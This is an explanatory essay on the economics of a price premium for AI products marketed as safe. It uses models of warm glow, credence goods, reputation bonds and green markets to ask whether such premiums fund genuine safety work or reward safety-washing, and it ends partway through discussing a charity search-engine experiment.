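# Paying more for "safe" AI: whether consumers' warm glow funds safety work or rewards safety-washing

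## Why people might pay more for an AI product called safe

A safety premium is the extra price, or the extra sales at the same price, that a product earns because buyers believe it is safer or more responsibly made. Developers of AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude may be able to earn one. The money could give them a reason to do safety work, meaning costly activity that lowers the risk from an AI system, such as testing, safeguards, safety research or delaying a release. It could also give them a reason merely to advertise such work. Which of these happens depends partly on why buyers pay. No known study directly measures what people would pay for the good feeling they get from supporting AI safety, so most of the evidence comes from theory and from related markets.

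Suppose a buyer who uses a chatbot for letters, recipes and the occasional medical question is choosing between two subscriptions that work equally well. One costs $20 a month. The other costs $24, and its maker advertises it as the responsible choice, from a company that tests its models carefully and holds back the dangerous ones. The buyer chooses the $24 subscription.

### Three reasons to pay the extra $4

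Buyers may want to protect themselves. A careful company might keep conversations private, and its chatbot might give fewer wrong answers about drug doses. Safety of this kind is a product feature, like good brakes on a car, and self-interest is enough to explain why someone would pay for it.

The buyer may also want to feel good about the purchase. Economists use the term "warm glow" for the satisfaction a person gets from doing good, whatever the act achieves. Part of it is private (intrinsic), and part comes from being seen to do good (extrinsic). *Measuring Consumer Perceived Warm-Glow for Technology Adoption Modeling* (Saravanos, Zheng and Zervoudakis, 2022) presents questionnaire scales for measuring both.

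Or the motive may be pure altruism, meaning the buyer cares about the result, such as a lower risk of an AI disaster, regardless of who achieves it.

One person can have all of these motives at once, but they would lead to different choices if the buyer learned that the safety claim was empty. Suppose a newspaper shows that the company's safety programme changed nothing, and that its models leak data, make mistakes and cause danger as much as the cheaper company's. A buyer who wanted protection then has no reason to pay the extra $4. A pure altruist has no reason to pay it either, and would do better to send the money to somebody who does reduce the risk.

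The prediction for warm glow is less clear. Strictly defined, warm glow is satisfaction from the act itself, so the buyer keeps the more expensive subscription. But people may need to believe an act does some good to enjoy having done it, in which case the newspaper story takes away that satisfaction too. Only experiments can show which reading is more accurate.

All these buyers behave identically until the story appears, so sales figures can't be used to tell them apart. They probably differ in how much they want evidence. Someone who wants privacy or lower risk gains by finding out whether the claim is true, while someone who mainly wants the warm glow gains much less and might lose a pleasant feeling.

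### Impure altruism

The economist James Andreoni formalized warm glow in his work on charity. Many earlier models treated donors as pure altruists, who care only about their own consumption and the total amount of good that charity provides. These models fit real giving badly. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that under pure altruism, the share of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows, so large charities with many small donors should hardly exist.

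Andreoni changed the assumption in *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989) and *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). The new donor has the utility function

U(x, G, g)

where U is how well off the donor feels, x is the donor's own consumption, g is the donor's own contribution, and G is the total supply of the public good: g plus everything that other people and the government contribute. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow*, a teaching handbook, sets this beside two simpler cases. A pure altruist has U(x, G). A purely "egoistic" giver, who wants only the glow, has U(x, g). The impure altruist has both terms, so a dollar given counts twice, once because it adds to G and once because the donor gave it.

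If the government taxes a donor one more dollar and spends it on the donor's favourite cause, a pure altruist gives exactly one dollar less, which returns x and G to their earlier levels. An impure altruist cuts the gift by less than a dollar, because giving brings a warm glow and paying the tax doesn't. Field studies of charity find that each dollar of public money displaces much less than a dollar of private giving, as the impure version predicts.

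Andreoni's donors always add to G when they give. A subscriber may not. Carrying the model over to AI therefore needs one more assumption, that g stands for the contribution the buyer believes they have made. Let x be what the buyer has left after paying for the $20 subscription, and suppose that the company spends the whole of the extra $4 on advertising. The buyer still prefers the "responsible" product whenever

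U(x − 4, G, 4) > U(x, G, 0).

G is the same on both sides of the inequality, so the purchase did nothing for safety. The buyer gave up $4 of other consumption for what they believed was a $4 contribution to safety, and found the exchange worth making. A company can therefore sell to this buyer without doing any safety work. The inequality doesn't rule out a company doing the work, and the conditions under which an honest seller can keep charging a premium need a separate formal treatment.

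### Safety for the user and safety for everyone

The word "safe" on an AI product covers two kinds of benefit. Privacy protection and fewer harmful errors benefit the person who uses the product. Safeguards against helping someone build a biological weapon, or research that reduces the risk of losing control of powerful AI, protect everyone, including people who don't use AI. Economists call this second kind of benefit a public good, because nobody can exclude people who don't pay for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's.

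A buyer personally gets almost none of the benefit from the public kind of safety. Suppose every dollar of safety work produces $1,000 of benefit, spread evenly over eight billion people. If the company spent the buyer's extra $4 a month, or $48 a year, entirely on safety work, the world would gain $48,000 and the buyer's share would be less than a thousandth of a cent. The buyer may even lose a little, since a model that refuses dangerous requests sometimes refuses innocent ones, and a delayed release means waiting for a better product. Self-interest can therefore justify paying more for privacy, but not for lower catastrophic risk.

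A pure altruist would count the whole $48,000, so the tiny personal share would not deter them. But as in Andreoni's 1988 result, they care about the total, and because other people are already adding to it, each further contributor has less reason to join in. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, also found that as a charity's output grows, the motive for giving shifts from altruism toward warm glow. They studied donations, and a subscription also buys a useful product, so the finding may not fully apply. Still, one subscription is tiny compared with all the safety work in the world, so if many ordinary customers do pay extra for public safety, warm glow is the most likely reason.

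Loose wording therefore makes the premium hard to measure. Someone who tells a survey they would pay more for "safe AI" may be thinking of the privacy of their own chat history, in which case their answer isn't evidence that they would fund work to prevent catastrophe.

### Why buyers cannot check

Shoppers can judge some qualities before they buy, such as the colour of a coat, and others after they have used the product, such as the taste of a coffee. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third group, credence qualities, which "although worthwhile, cannot be evaluated in normal use". A good with such a quality is a credence good. In their example, a patient recovers after having an appendix removed but still does not know whether it was diseased.

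AI safety fits the description, though writers on AI seldom use the term. A user will catch some bad answers but will not see what happens to stored conversations. The public part of safety is far harder to judge. If a developer's safeguards cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, the probability of a year without one rises only from 99% to 99.5%. A quiet year therefore gives the customer practically no information about whether the safeguards exist, and decades of satisfied use would add little.

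Outsiders with more time and expertise also have trouble checking these claims. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) compares exaggerated claims about AI with exaggerated claims about the environment and finds that both arise because companies know more than their stakeholders and outsiders struggle to verify technical claims. The problem may be worse for AI safety. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that people can measure a company's carbon emissions or look at how it treats its animals, whereas nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety. The post's author replied that the right approach to climate and humane food is less settled than that implies. Still, regulators can measure a chimney's emissions but have no comparable way to measure the chance that a future model escapes control.

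When buyers cannot see quality, careful and careless sellers can charge the same price, but the careful ones have higher costs. In the standard economic account, poor products may then drive out good ones. Buyers of many products eventually learn from experience which sellers are careless, but buyers of a credence good may never find out. One solution is assurance, which is evidence, checked by someone other than the seller, that safety work was done and had its effect. Without assurance, a company can use a cheap label, which is a safety claim or mark that costs little and can be displayed without doing the work it implies.

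### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting a product or company as safer than its safety work warrants. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", which the New York environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in a 1986 essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to save the environment. Westerveld observed that the hotels often made little other effort to save energy, and that reusing towels saved them money on laundry.

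In July 2022, Adam Scholl proposed the AI version in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. His examples were the towel notices and a two-acre butterfly preserve in California. By one critical account, the oil company Chevron spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected that as more money and attention flowed into AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), more people would have a reason to exaggerate their part in it. The term may be older, since a commenter remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

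*Beware safety-washing* described ways a company might safety-wash, such as choosing whichever approach to safety suits its business, or setting up a safety team, featuring it in the press and giving it little power. The post also raised the economic concern that a company has less reason to do safety work if the label already gets it customers' approval.

Researchers have since used the term "safety-washing" for a technical problem. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether tests that developers present as measures of safety actually measure general ability. They scored 26 chat models on capability, using 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and correlated those scores with the models' results on safety tests. For MT-Bench, a conversation test that they class under alignment, the correlation was 78.7%; they treated anything below 40% as low. A developer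 could therefore raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model, and report progress on safety without doing any extra safety work. The models studied are now old, but the problem is a general one. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper, uses the term similarly, to mean systematically overestimating how safe language models are.

Whether a company is safety-washing depends on the gap between how it presents its work and what it does. A company that works on bias or medical errors, and describes that work accurately, is not safety-washing merely because a critic cares more about extinction. The accusation is easy to abuse, and the commenter who contrasted AI safety with carbon emissions also worried that people would use it to attack anyone with a different idea of safety. Safety-washing doesn't require bad faith. Scholl guessed that some hotels put up their notices sincerely, and that the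 notices did slightly more good than harm.

### Who pays for AI

Only subscribers can pay a premium on a subscription, and most users of AI chatbots don't subscribe. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 US users in March 2026 and found that 25.5% had a paid subscription. The others could show a preference for safety only by choosing one free product over another, which brings the developer money only indirectly.

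Users get a lot of value from these products. The survey asked people whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. The researchers estimated an average value of $98 a month in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026. Across all adult US users, that is a gain of $116 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. By comparison, they estimated worldwide consumer revenue at $14.2 billion for 2025.

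Those sums measure the compensation people say they would want for losing something they already have, which tends to exceed what they would pay to get it, so they don't show how much a responsible company could charge. High valuations from a minority also raise the average. The median was about $11 in 2026 (for 2025 the paper gives both $3.39 and $2.27), so half of users would give up every chatbot for a month for less than the $20 subscription in the example costs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but their question covered all the tools together, so it could not have detected a premium for one brand over another.

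Consumer subscriptions are also only one source of income. Anthropic, which makes Claude, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, this came from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, with no advertising. The company presents itself as a responsible developer. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes its legal structure as consistent with a "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", but this is the seller's own description and no substitute for assurance.

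*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported that usage-based sales made up 80% of that revenue. This figure splits revenue by payment method, so it does not show how much came from households. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* (June 2026) separately estimates that business clients account for about 80% of the company's trade. The market-research firm also expected 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini, so other developers may depend more on the public.

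Business customers can pay for safety too, but their motives are probably different. A bank choosing a chatbot for its staff has strong reasons to avoid leaks and costly errors. The manager who signs the contract may feel some warm glow about picking a responsible supplier, but is spending the bank's money and has to justify the price to others.

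## Theory: when a premium pays for safety work and when it pays for a label

Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to sell its chatbot as the responsible choice. It has n paying customers, and each will pay a premium of m dollars a year if they believe the claim. The safety work that the claim implies costs F dollars a year, net of any money it saves, for example by preventing errors that would have driven customers away. A label alone, such as a badge on the website or a page of principles, costs about nothing.

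If the developer makes no claim, it earns no premium and spends nothing. If it does the work and advertises it, it gains nm − F a year. If it uses the label without doing the work, it collects nm and avoids spending F, but each year there is a probability p that somebody exposes the label as false, which costs the company D dollars. Its average gain is then nm − pD a year.

Doing the work is therefore better than staying silent when

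nm > F,

and better than a false label when nm − F > nm − pD, which simplifies to

pD > F.

The funding condition is nm > F, and the honesty condition is pD > F. The premium cancels out of the honesty condition because honest and dishonest companies both collect it. Buyers who pay more for "responsible" AI make safety work affordable, but they don't increase a company's incentive to do the work rather than pretend to, unless their money also raises D.

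In an invented example, ten million customers each pay an extra $2 a month, which brings in $240 million a year. The safety work costs $150 million, so the funding condition holds with $90 million to spare. If exposure costs the company three years of premium, or $720 million, honesty is more profitable when p is above 150/720, or about 21%. If buyers are forgiving and the company loses only 30% of that sum, or $216 million, p has to be above about 69%.

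| Yearly chance of exposure | Gain from honest work | Average gain from a false label, D = $720m | Average gain from a false label, D = $216m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90m | $168m | $218m |
| 30% | $90m | $24m | $175m |
| 70% | $90m | −$264m | $89m |

For a credence good, p may be far lower than any of these values. If p were 1% a year, D would have to exceed $15 billion for honesty to pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

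The honesty condition is a case of an older rule about signals, which *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on environmental ratings, traces to Michael Spence's 1973 analysis of the labour market. Buyers can learn from a signal only if it costs low-quality firms enough more than high-quality ones to deter imitation. A badge costs every company the same, so buyers learn nothing from it by itself. The expected penalty pD falls only on a company whose badge is false, and it must be large enough to make lying the more expensive choice.

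Both conditions assume a company that cares only about profit. Managers who care about safety might do the work at a loss for as long as they have the money. Both conditions can also hold when the premium changes nothing. If the company would have done the same $150 million of work anyway, because a law required it or its business customers insisted, it keeps the $240 million.

### The premium as a bond

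If no court punishes the false label, all of D has to come from customers leaving. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that threat is enough to deter cheating. They assumed that no third party enforces promises, that managers don't value honesty for its own sake, and that customers share information, so if a seller cheats one buyer, all of them know by the next period.

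Even then, a company will cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because the future sales it would lose earn no profit. The price must therefore stay above cost, so that an honest company has future profits to lose. Klein and Leffler compared this premium to "protection money" that consumers pay to make the seller keep its promise. It works like a bond that the company forfeits if it breaks that promise.

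The bond consists of the profit from the premium, so it is smaller than the revenue. In the example, the honest company keeps only $90 million of each year's $240 million. If exposure ended the premium for three years, the company would also stop paying for the safety work, so it would lose $270 million in honest profit and the threshold would be 56%. The 21% threshold applies to a company that loses $720 million outright, or that had planned to keep collecting the premium without doing the work.

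A larger premium acts as a larger bond only if the company loses it when exposed. Under the simpler calculation, doubling the premium to $4 a month raises the cost of three lost years to $1.44 billion and lowers the threshold for p from 21% to about 10%. But some buyers would keep subscribing after exposure for the warm glow of the purchase itself. Their payments help meet the funding condition but add nothing to D. If these buyers provide half the revenue from the original $2 premium, exposure costs the company $360 million instead of $720 million, and p has to be above 42%.

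High profits normally attract competitors. Klein and Leffler argued that companies in this position compete by spending on things with no resale value, such as logos, expensive shop fittings and advertising, until the profits only just repay the spending. A company that loses its customers loses that investment too, so heavy advertising can be a good sign. This counts against treating every dollar a developer spends promoting its responsibility as evidence of safety-washing. However, the argument holds only if customers would eventually find out, and if p is close to zero, the advertising puts almost nothing at risk.

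The main difficulty in applying Klein and Leffler's result to AI is that they had in mind qualities that people discover by using the product, such as a quiet motor or a colourfast shirt. The public kind of AI safety is a credence quality, so using a chatbot doesn't reveal it.

They also pointed out that no premium can keep a company honest in its last period if everybody knows when it will stop trading, because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay extra in that period, so the period before it becomes the last one that matters. The same reasoning then rules out a premium in that period, and so on back to the first. The premium can still work as a bond if nobody knows the date. An AI developer that expects to run out of cash next year, or thinks the next model will decide who wins the market, may be close to a last period.

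Klein and Leffler's basic model also assumes that buyers know what quality costs to produce, because otherwise they can't tell whether a premium is large enough to keep the seller honest. Few subscribers could say how $2 a month compares with a developer's safety budget.

### What low detection does to the price

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gave the size of the bond a simple formula. The final version is *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Let P be the price, c the cost of the promised quality, c₀ the cost of the lowest quality that anyone can sell, and r the interest rate per period. A seller who keeps the promise for ever earns P − c every period, which is worth (P − c)(1 + r)/r today. A seller who cuts quality, takes the high price once and leaves the market gets P − c₀. Honesty is just worthwhile when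 these are equal, and solving for the price gives

P = c + r(c − c₀).

The seller's margin is the interest on the money that cheating would save. In the AI example, skipping the safety work saves $150 million a year. At 5% interest, the margin is $7.5 million, so a premium of $157.5 million would be enough. The actual premium of $240 million looks like more than enough.

But this version assumes that buyers always discover the truth after one period. Shapiro pointed out that some attributes, such as safety features, are hard to detect even after purchase, and showed that the effect is the same as a higher interest rate. If buyers learn the truth with probability p each period, r/p takes the place of r. The condition for an honest premium becomes

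nm ≥ F(1 + r/p).

*Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) derives an equivalent condition for companies that promise to support a good cause, assuming that a company caught cheating loses its premium for ever. At 5% interest, the example's $240 million satisfies the condition if p is at least 8.3%. This threshold is lower than the 21% above because the loss is permanent instead of lasting three years. If p is 5%, buyers have to pay $300 million a year for $150 million of work. If p is 1%, they have to pay $900 million a year, of which $750 million is profit that helps safety only by giving the company something to lose. As p approaches zero, the required premium grows without limit.

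Slow discovery raises the required premium much less when it is certain. If the truth about each year's work always came out after five years, the premium would have to be about $191 million under Shapiro's formula. A developer whose internal records will one day become public, perhaps in a lawsuit, may therefore have more reason to be honest than one whose records will probably never come out.

Legal minimum standards also help in Shapiro's model, because a developer that must still meet the minimum saves less by cheating. Suppose the law made every developer do $100 million of the $150 million of work. A false label would then save only $50 million, and with D at $720 million the threshold would fall from 21% to 7%. Shapiro also counted a drawback, since a minimum standard removes cheap products that some buyers would rather have. The minimum must also be enforced, and a regulator may have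 as much trouble seeing inside an AI company as its customers do.

### Outsiders who inform the buyers

Customers don't need to check a quality themselves if somebody else checks it for them. In *Saints and Markets*, Feddersen and Gilligan (2001) used a game-theoretic model with incomplete information to study a market for credence goods, whose true quality consumers never learn, either before or after they buy. They found that an activist who supplies information can change what companies and consumers do and make the market work better for society. The activist can also sustain a market in which companies offer different levels of a credence quality.

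This may be the most encouraging of the theoretical results for AI, because it doesn't require users to discover anything by using the product. However, it shows what can happen, not how often it will. An activist also needs information to supply, and developers keep their training runs and unreleased models private.

In the model with one company, a competent activist raises p. An incompetent or malicious one may do harm, because honest companies also suffer from exposure stories that are wrong. Suppose an honest company faces a probability e each year of a false accusation that buyers believe. Its average gain is then nm − F − eD, and the honesty condition becomes

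(p − e)D > F.

With p at 30% and D at $720 million, the left-hand side is $216 million if false accusations never happen, so honesty is more profitable. If e is 10%, the left-hand side falls to $144 million, and the company does better to save the $150 million and risk being caught. Careless accusations of safety-washing can therefore weaken the incentive that accurate ones create.

An honest company might also pay for its own checks. Besley and Ghatak suggested that companies may seek certification or invite campaign groups or other third parties to inspect them, because better monitoring makes their promises believable. In the permanent-loss version of the example, a company facing a 5% chance of detection can't make a credible promise, because it would need a $300 million premium and has only $240 million. If an auditor raised the chance to 10%, the company would need only $225 million,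 and could pay up to $15 million a year for the audit. Besley and Ghatak added that this works only where something keeps competitors out, such as a patent or an established brand. Otherwise, new entrants drive expected profits to zero, and the company has nothing to gain by paying for inspection.

### Paying for more safety work or for the label

So far F has been a fixed amount that the company either spends or doesn't. In practice, a developer decides how much safety work to do. Let s be its yearly spending on safety, and let the premium from each customer be m(s), which may rise with s. Ignoring deception for the moment, the company chooses s to make

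n·m(s) − s

as large as possible. It keeps spending until another dollar of safety work brings in exactly one more dollar of premium, which is where n·m′(s) = 1. The slope m′(s) measures how much more a customer pays when the company does a little more. It determines the amount of safety work, whatever the height of the premium.

Businesses that use AI may give the curve a slope, at least for some kinds of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one provider selling a language model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's reputation suffers after its chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice. A safer model reduces these costs, so the provider can negotiate a higher access fee, even though nobody holds it responsible for the accident.

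The provider may still spend too little on safety. It chooses that spending before it negotiates fees, so it pays the full cost of an improvement while the firms keep part of the gain. Tsoy excluded catastrophic risks and modeled errors that become rarer with more safety training. The model therefore supports the idea that self-interested business customers will pay for reliability, but it doesn't show whether anyone will pay for safety that protects everyone else.

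Suppose a customer wants only a warm glow and gets it from buying a product with the label. The label requires L dollars of safety work, and someone reliably checks that the company has done it. The customer pays the full premium if s is at least L and no premium if s is lower. If nm > L, the company spends exactly L, because the slope m′(s) is zero above L and another dollar of safety work would earn it nothing.

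With ten million such customers paying $24 a year, a label that requires $40 million of work produces $40 million of work and $200 million of profit. At the same price, the same customers would fund $150 million of work if the label required that much, and none if it required nothing. Warm glow of this kind can pay for safety, but the amount depends entirely on who writes and checks the standard, and customers will not notice if the standard is weak. A company that writes its own standard has a strong incentive to set L close to zero.

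This conclusion depends on the assumption that the glow comes from the label and is the same size however much safety work the developer does. Economic theory doesn't require this, since in Andreoni's model the glow depends on the size of the gift. If customers could see how much safety work a developer did, and felt a stronger glow when it did more, m(s) would slope upward and the developer would have a reason to do more than the minimum. Experiments on scope insensitivity can help show which assumption fits real buyers.

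### A market with many companies

Besley and Ghatak assumed the more favourable kind of glow in one version of their model. The model also shows how competition affects a premium. All companies make the same private product at the same cost. Each company also chooses how much of a public good to supply with every unit it sells, and each unit of the public good costs it α dollars. Some customers care about the public good and the others are neutral. Any company may enter the market, and in the basic version customers can rely on companies' promises.

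The market then splits in two. Neutral customers buy a plain version at cost, while caring customers buy an ethical version whose higher price exactly covers the cost of the public good that comes with it. In this model, companies can fund good causes even under competition, contrary to what critics had argued, because the caring customers pay for them. The neutral customers are no worse off.

The amount is too small, though. Let f(g) be the value that each caring customer places on the total supply g, and let n be the number of caring customers. The market stops where

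f′(g) = α,

that is, where one more unit is worth its cost to a single customer. But every caring customer benefits from each unit, so the best amount for them as a group is where n·f′(g) = α. The market supplies exactly as much as these people would have supplied by making separate voluntary donations, with the same temptation to leave it to others.

The gap can be enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that f(g) = a·ln(g), where a measures how much each customer cares. The market then supplies a/α units, and the best amount is n times that. With ten million caring customers, the market supplies one ten-millionth of what they would collectively want.

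Adding warm glow narrows the gap. If each customer also enjoys v(θ) from the amount θ that comes with their own purchase, supply settles where v′(θ) + f′(nθ) = α. Besley and Ghatak wrote that this leaves their results essentially unchanged. That is true of the equilibrium's form, but the quantities can change a great deal. If v(θ) = b·ln(θ), total supply is (a + nb)/α. Warm glow contributes nb/α, which grows with the number of customers, while concern about the result contributes a fixed a/α. In a market of millions, almost all the supply therefore comes from warm glow, which fits Andreoni's result about large charities.

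Competition also limits how demanding an ethical product can be. Besley and Ghatak showed that a somewhat higher standard would make every caring customer better off if all the ethical companies kept to it. They can't maintain it in an open market, because a rival can offer a slightly lower standard at a slightly lower price. Each customer who switches saves money and loses only a little of the public good, so soon everyone switches. A developer that delays its releases for safety may face a rival with shorter delays and a cheaper subscription, even if both companies are honest about what they do.

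When customers can't rely on promises, the honesty condition raises the price of the public good, because they must pay for the work and also for the extra profit that keeps the company honest. So they buy less of it.

The leading AI developers differ from the companies in this model in important ways. There are only a few of them, their products and costs are not identical, and newcomers can't easily enter the market. They might earn profits they could spend on safety or anything else. The cost of their safety work also isn't proportional to the number of units they sell.

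### Fixed costs and competitors

Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same whether one million or a hundred million people use it, so a large company can meet the funding condition with a smaller premium per customer. If ten million customers pay the premium, funding $150 million of work a year takes $15 from each, or $1.25 a month. If only one million pay, it takes $12.50 a month from each, which few people would add to a $20 subscription.

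A large company also has a stronger incentive to be honest than a small one. Both save $150 million by skipping the work, but the large one has more premium revenue to lose. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where customers judge quality imperfectly even after use, and found that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality. In the model, high-quality companies have more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied, so the mechanism works only if some customers notice bad quality.

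In Besley and Ghatak's model, every sale adds a little of the public good. But safety tests are a fixed cost. Once an AI developer has paid for them, another subscriber adds $24 a year to its profits and may add nothing to its safety work. A buyer who wants the purchase to increase safety work would need the company to commit a share of each subscription to safety, and a way to check that this money adds to the existing budget.

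The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was more pessimistic about such markets. It cited theory and evidence from other fields that companies in highly competitive markets tend to invest too little in safety when fixed costs are high, extra users cost little to serve, and products become more valuable as more people use them. The AI market has these features, but the report noted that direct studies of safety investment in it were lacking at the time.

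Competitors can also benefit from safety work that they didn't pay for. If a developer publishes a better way to stop models from deceiving users, other developers can adopt it and truthfully say that their products are just as safe. The world is then safer, but customers no longer have a reason to pay the discoverer a premium. A company that foresees this may prefer safety work that is easy to keep to itself or easy to show off. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these benefits to others, together with large upfront costs, probably lead to too little exploratory safety research. It describes public grants as essential, and suggests that compulsory insurance, through a body owned jointly by insurers or developers, could in effect make the industry fund research collectively.

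*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also argues for joint safety research as a way for developers to avoid a race to the bottom. Sharing the cost makes the funding condition easier to meet in one respect, because it lowers each company's F. But joint research removes a difference between the companies that customers might have paid for, so the companies would have to fund it from something other than a premium over their rivals.

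Developers might instead share a label. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) treats voluntary environmental programmes as clubs whose members all enjoy a better reputation that outsiders don't share. It describes a tension between crowding, the usual problem of clubs, and free-riding, the usual problem of public goods. Each new member of an AI safety label would bring more safety work but might make the label less distinctive. Members would also depend on one another's honesty. Klein and Leffler noted that when buyers can't tell which company made a product, one company's poor quality reduces sales across the whole industry, so that company bears only part of the loss. Something similar could happen if a scandal at one member discredited the label for all.

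Delaying a release is safety work too, and it may cost much more than testing. If waiting three months meant losing $300 million of sales to a faster rival, F in the example would rise from $150 million to $450 million, and a premium of $240 million would no longer cover it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies three forces that keep AI companies racing: impatience, the contest to get ahead, and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) asks when profit-maximizing companies would slow down without government intervention, and finds conditions under which they race forever. Neither result concerns a consumer premium. In principle, a premium for slower companies would weaken the incentive to race, but it would have to match the value of being first.

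### Whether the purchase replaces other support

Even a premium that funds real safety work may add less to safety than it appears to, because buyers might otherwise have supported safety in another way. Kotchen (2006) analysed this problem for environmental products in *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods*. People in the model can buy an ordinary private good, donate to a public good, or buy a green product that provides some of both. Kotchen found that, under reasonable conditions, introducing green products can improve or worsen environmental quality and social welfare.

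The simplest case is a green product that only bundles a purchase with a donation, as when a shop passes part of the price to charity. If the bundle has no technical advantage over buying and donating separately, Kotchen's model predicts that total donations stay the same, because people who buy it reduce their direct donations by the same amount.

Suppose somebody gives $60 a year to a charity that funds AI safety research. They switch to the responsible subscription, which costs an extra $24 a year, and cut their donation by $24 because they feel the subscription already supports safety. If the developer spends the whole $24 on equally useful work, total support for safety is still $60. In the example above, the developer spends only $150 million of its $240 million, or $15 of each customer's $24, so the total falls to $51. If the label is false, or if one more subscriber doesn't change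 a fixed safety budget, it falls to $36.

An AI product can reduce support for safety research even when its seller deceives no one. Kotchen's *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption* (2003) shows that making a green product cheaper or better can reduce a person's demand for environmental quality, because it displaces direct donations. An AI subscription that combined good privacy with some support for safety research could have the same effect. For someone who used to pay for a private service and donate separately, the subscription would make privacy cheaper, so they might choose more privacy and support less research.

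There are also reasons to expect a gain. Besley and Ghatak argued that companies have an advantage over charities when the public good comes from how the product is made. A shoe manufacturer can stop using child labour far more cheaply than a charity can persuade it to stop, and a developer is similarly well placed to test and restrict its own models. If a dollar of the developer's safety work did as much good as two dollars of the charity's, the $15 would be worth $30 in donations, and the total in the example would rise from $60 to the equivalent of $66. But a charity's managers can't legally distribute the money to themselves as profit, so Besley and Ghatak's model favours charities when monitoring is equally good and costs are the same.

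Most subscribers probably give nothing to AI safety research, so they have no donation to cut. Any part of their premium that funds additional safety work is a net gain. The premium is most likely to displace donations from the small group who already give, and they are probably also among the most likely to buy the responsible product.

Kotchen's model deals with money, but people can also support safety by asking for laws. Buying a subscription doesn't limit how people vote, so one kind of support doesn't have to fall as the other rises. But customers who believe their purchases are taking care of the problem may see less need for rules. If they stopped pressing for minimum standards and penalties for false claims, they would weaken the measures that make an honest label more profitable than a false one.

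## Experiments on warm glow and technology: do people prefer quiet signals to open ones?

A company that sells a responsible chatbot could give its customers a badge, post about them on social media, or leave them to enjoy their choice in private. The best option depends on whether customers mainly want the intrinsic part of warm glow or the extrinsic part, which needs an audience.

The experiment closest to this question is about a search engine. Saravanos and colleagues concluded from it that people like technology that flatters them, if it does so subtly. Their data don't test that conclusion, and some of the figures suggest a different one.

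### A search engine that gives to charity

The researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. After removing 29 people who failed attention checks, they had 340 participants. Everyone read about a free search engine that worked just like Google but came from a new organisation. What else they read depended on their group:

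- The control group read nothing more.
- The posts group read that using the search engine would lead to posts on their social media, announcing that they supported a charity of their choice.
- The donation group read that using it would lead to an anonymous donation to a charity of their choice.
- The last group read about both the posts and the donation.

Participants then rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7. The extrinsic warm-glow score was the average of their ratings for three statements: that using the search engine fitted the impression they wanted to give of being a good person, that they were eager for friends and acquaintances to learn about it, and that it let them express a more distinctive personal image. The statements for intrinsic warm glow were that they would feel good about spending money on others as well as themselves, that they felt comfortable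 donating to a good cause this way, and that they were pleased to do a good deed while getting a service.

| Group | People | Extrinsic warm glow | Intrinsic warm glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 83 | 3.37 | 4.50 |
| Posts | 84 | 3.89 | 4.79 |
| Anonymous donation | 84 | 4.52 | 5.95 |
| Posts and donation | 89 | 4.18 | 5.71 |

The anonymous donation had a large effect, raising intrinsic warm glow by 1.45 points compared with the control group. It also raised extrinsic warm glow by 1.15 points, even though the gift was anonymous. Saravanos and colleagues took this to mean that the two kinds of glow are hard to separate. A simpler reason may be that people who give anonymously can still tell their friends.

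The intrinsic score also has a weakness, because its statements mention donating and doing a good deed. Someone who has just read about a donation has more reason to agree with them, whatever they feel. One statement mentions spending money, although the search engine was free.

The study involved no AI safety claim and no price, and it didn't measure willingness to pay. Each participant saw only one of the four versions, so participants didn't say which they would prefer.

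### Why the study doesn't show that people prefer subtle signals

Saravanos and colleagues expected the posts to raise extrinsic warm glow. They pooled the 173 people who had read about posts and compared them with the 167 who hadn't. The first group averaged 4.04 and the second 3.95, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers inferred that people want products to nourish their ego, but "want this to be subtle".

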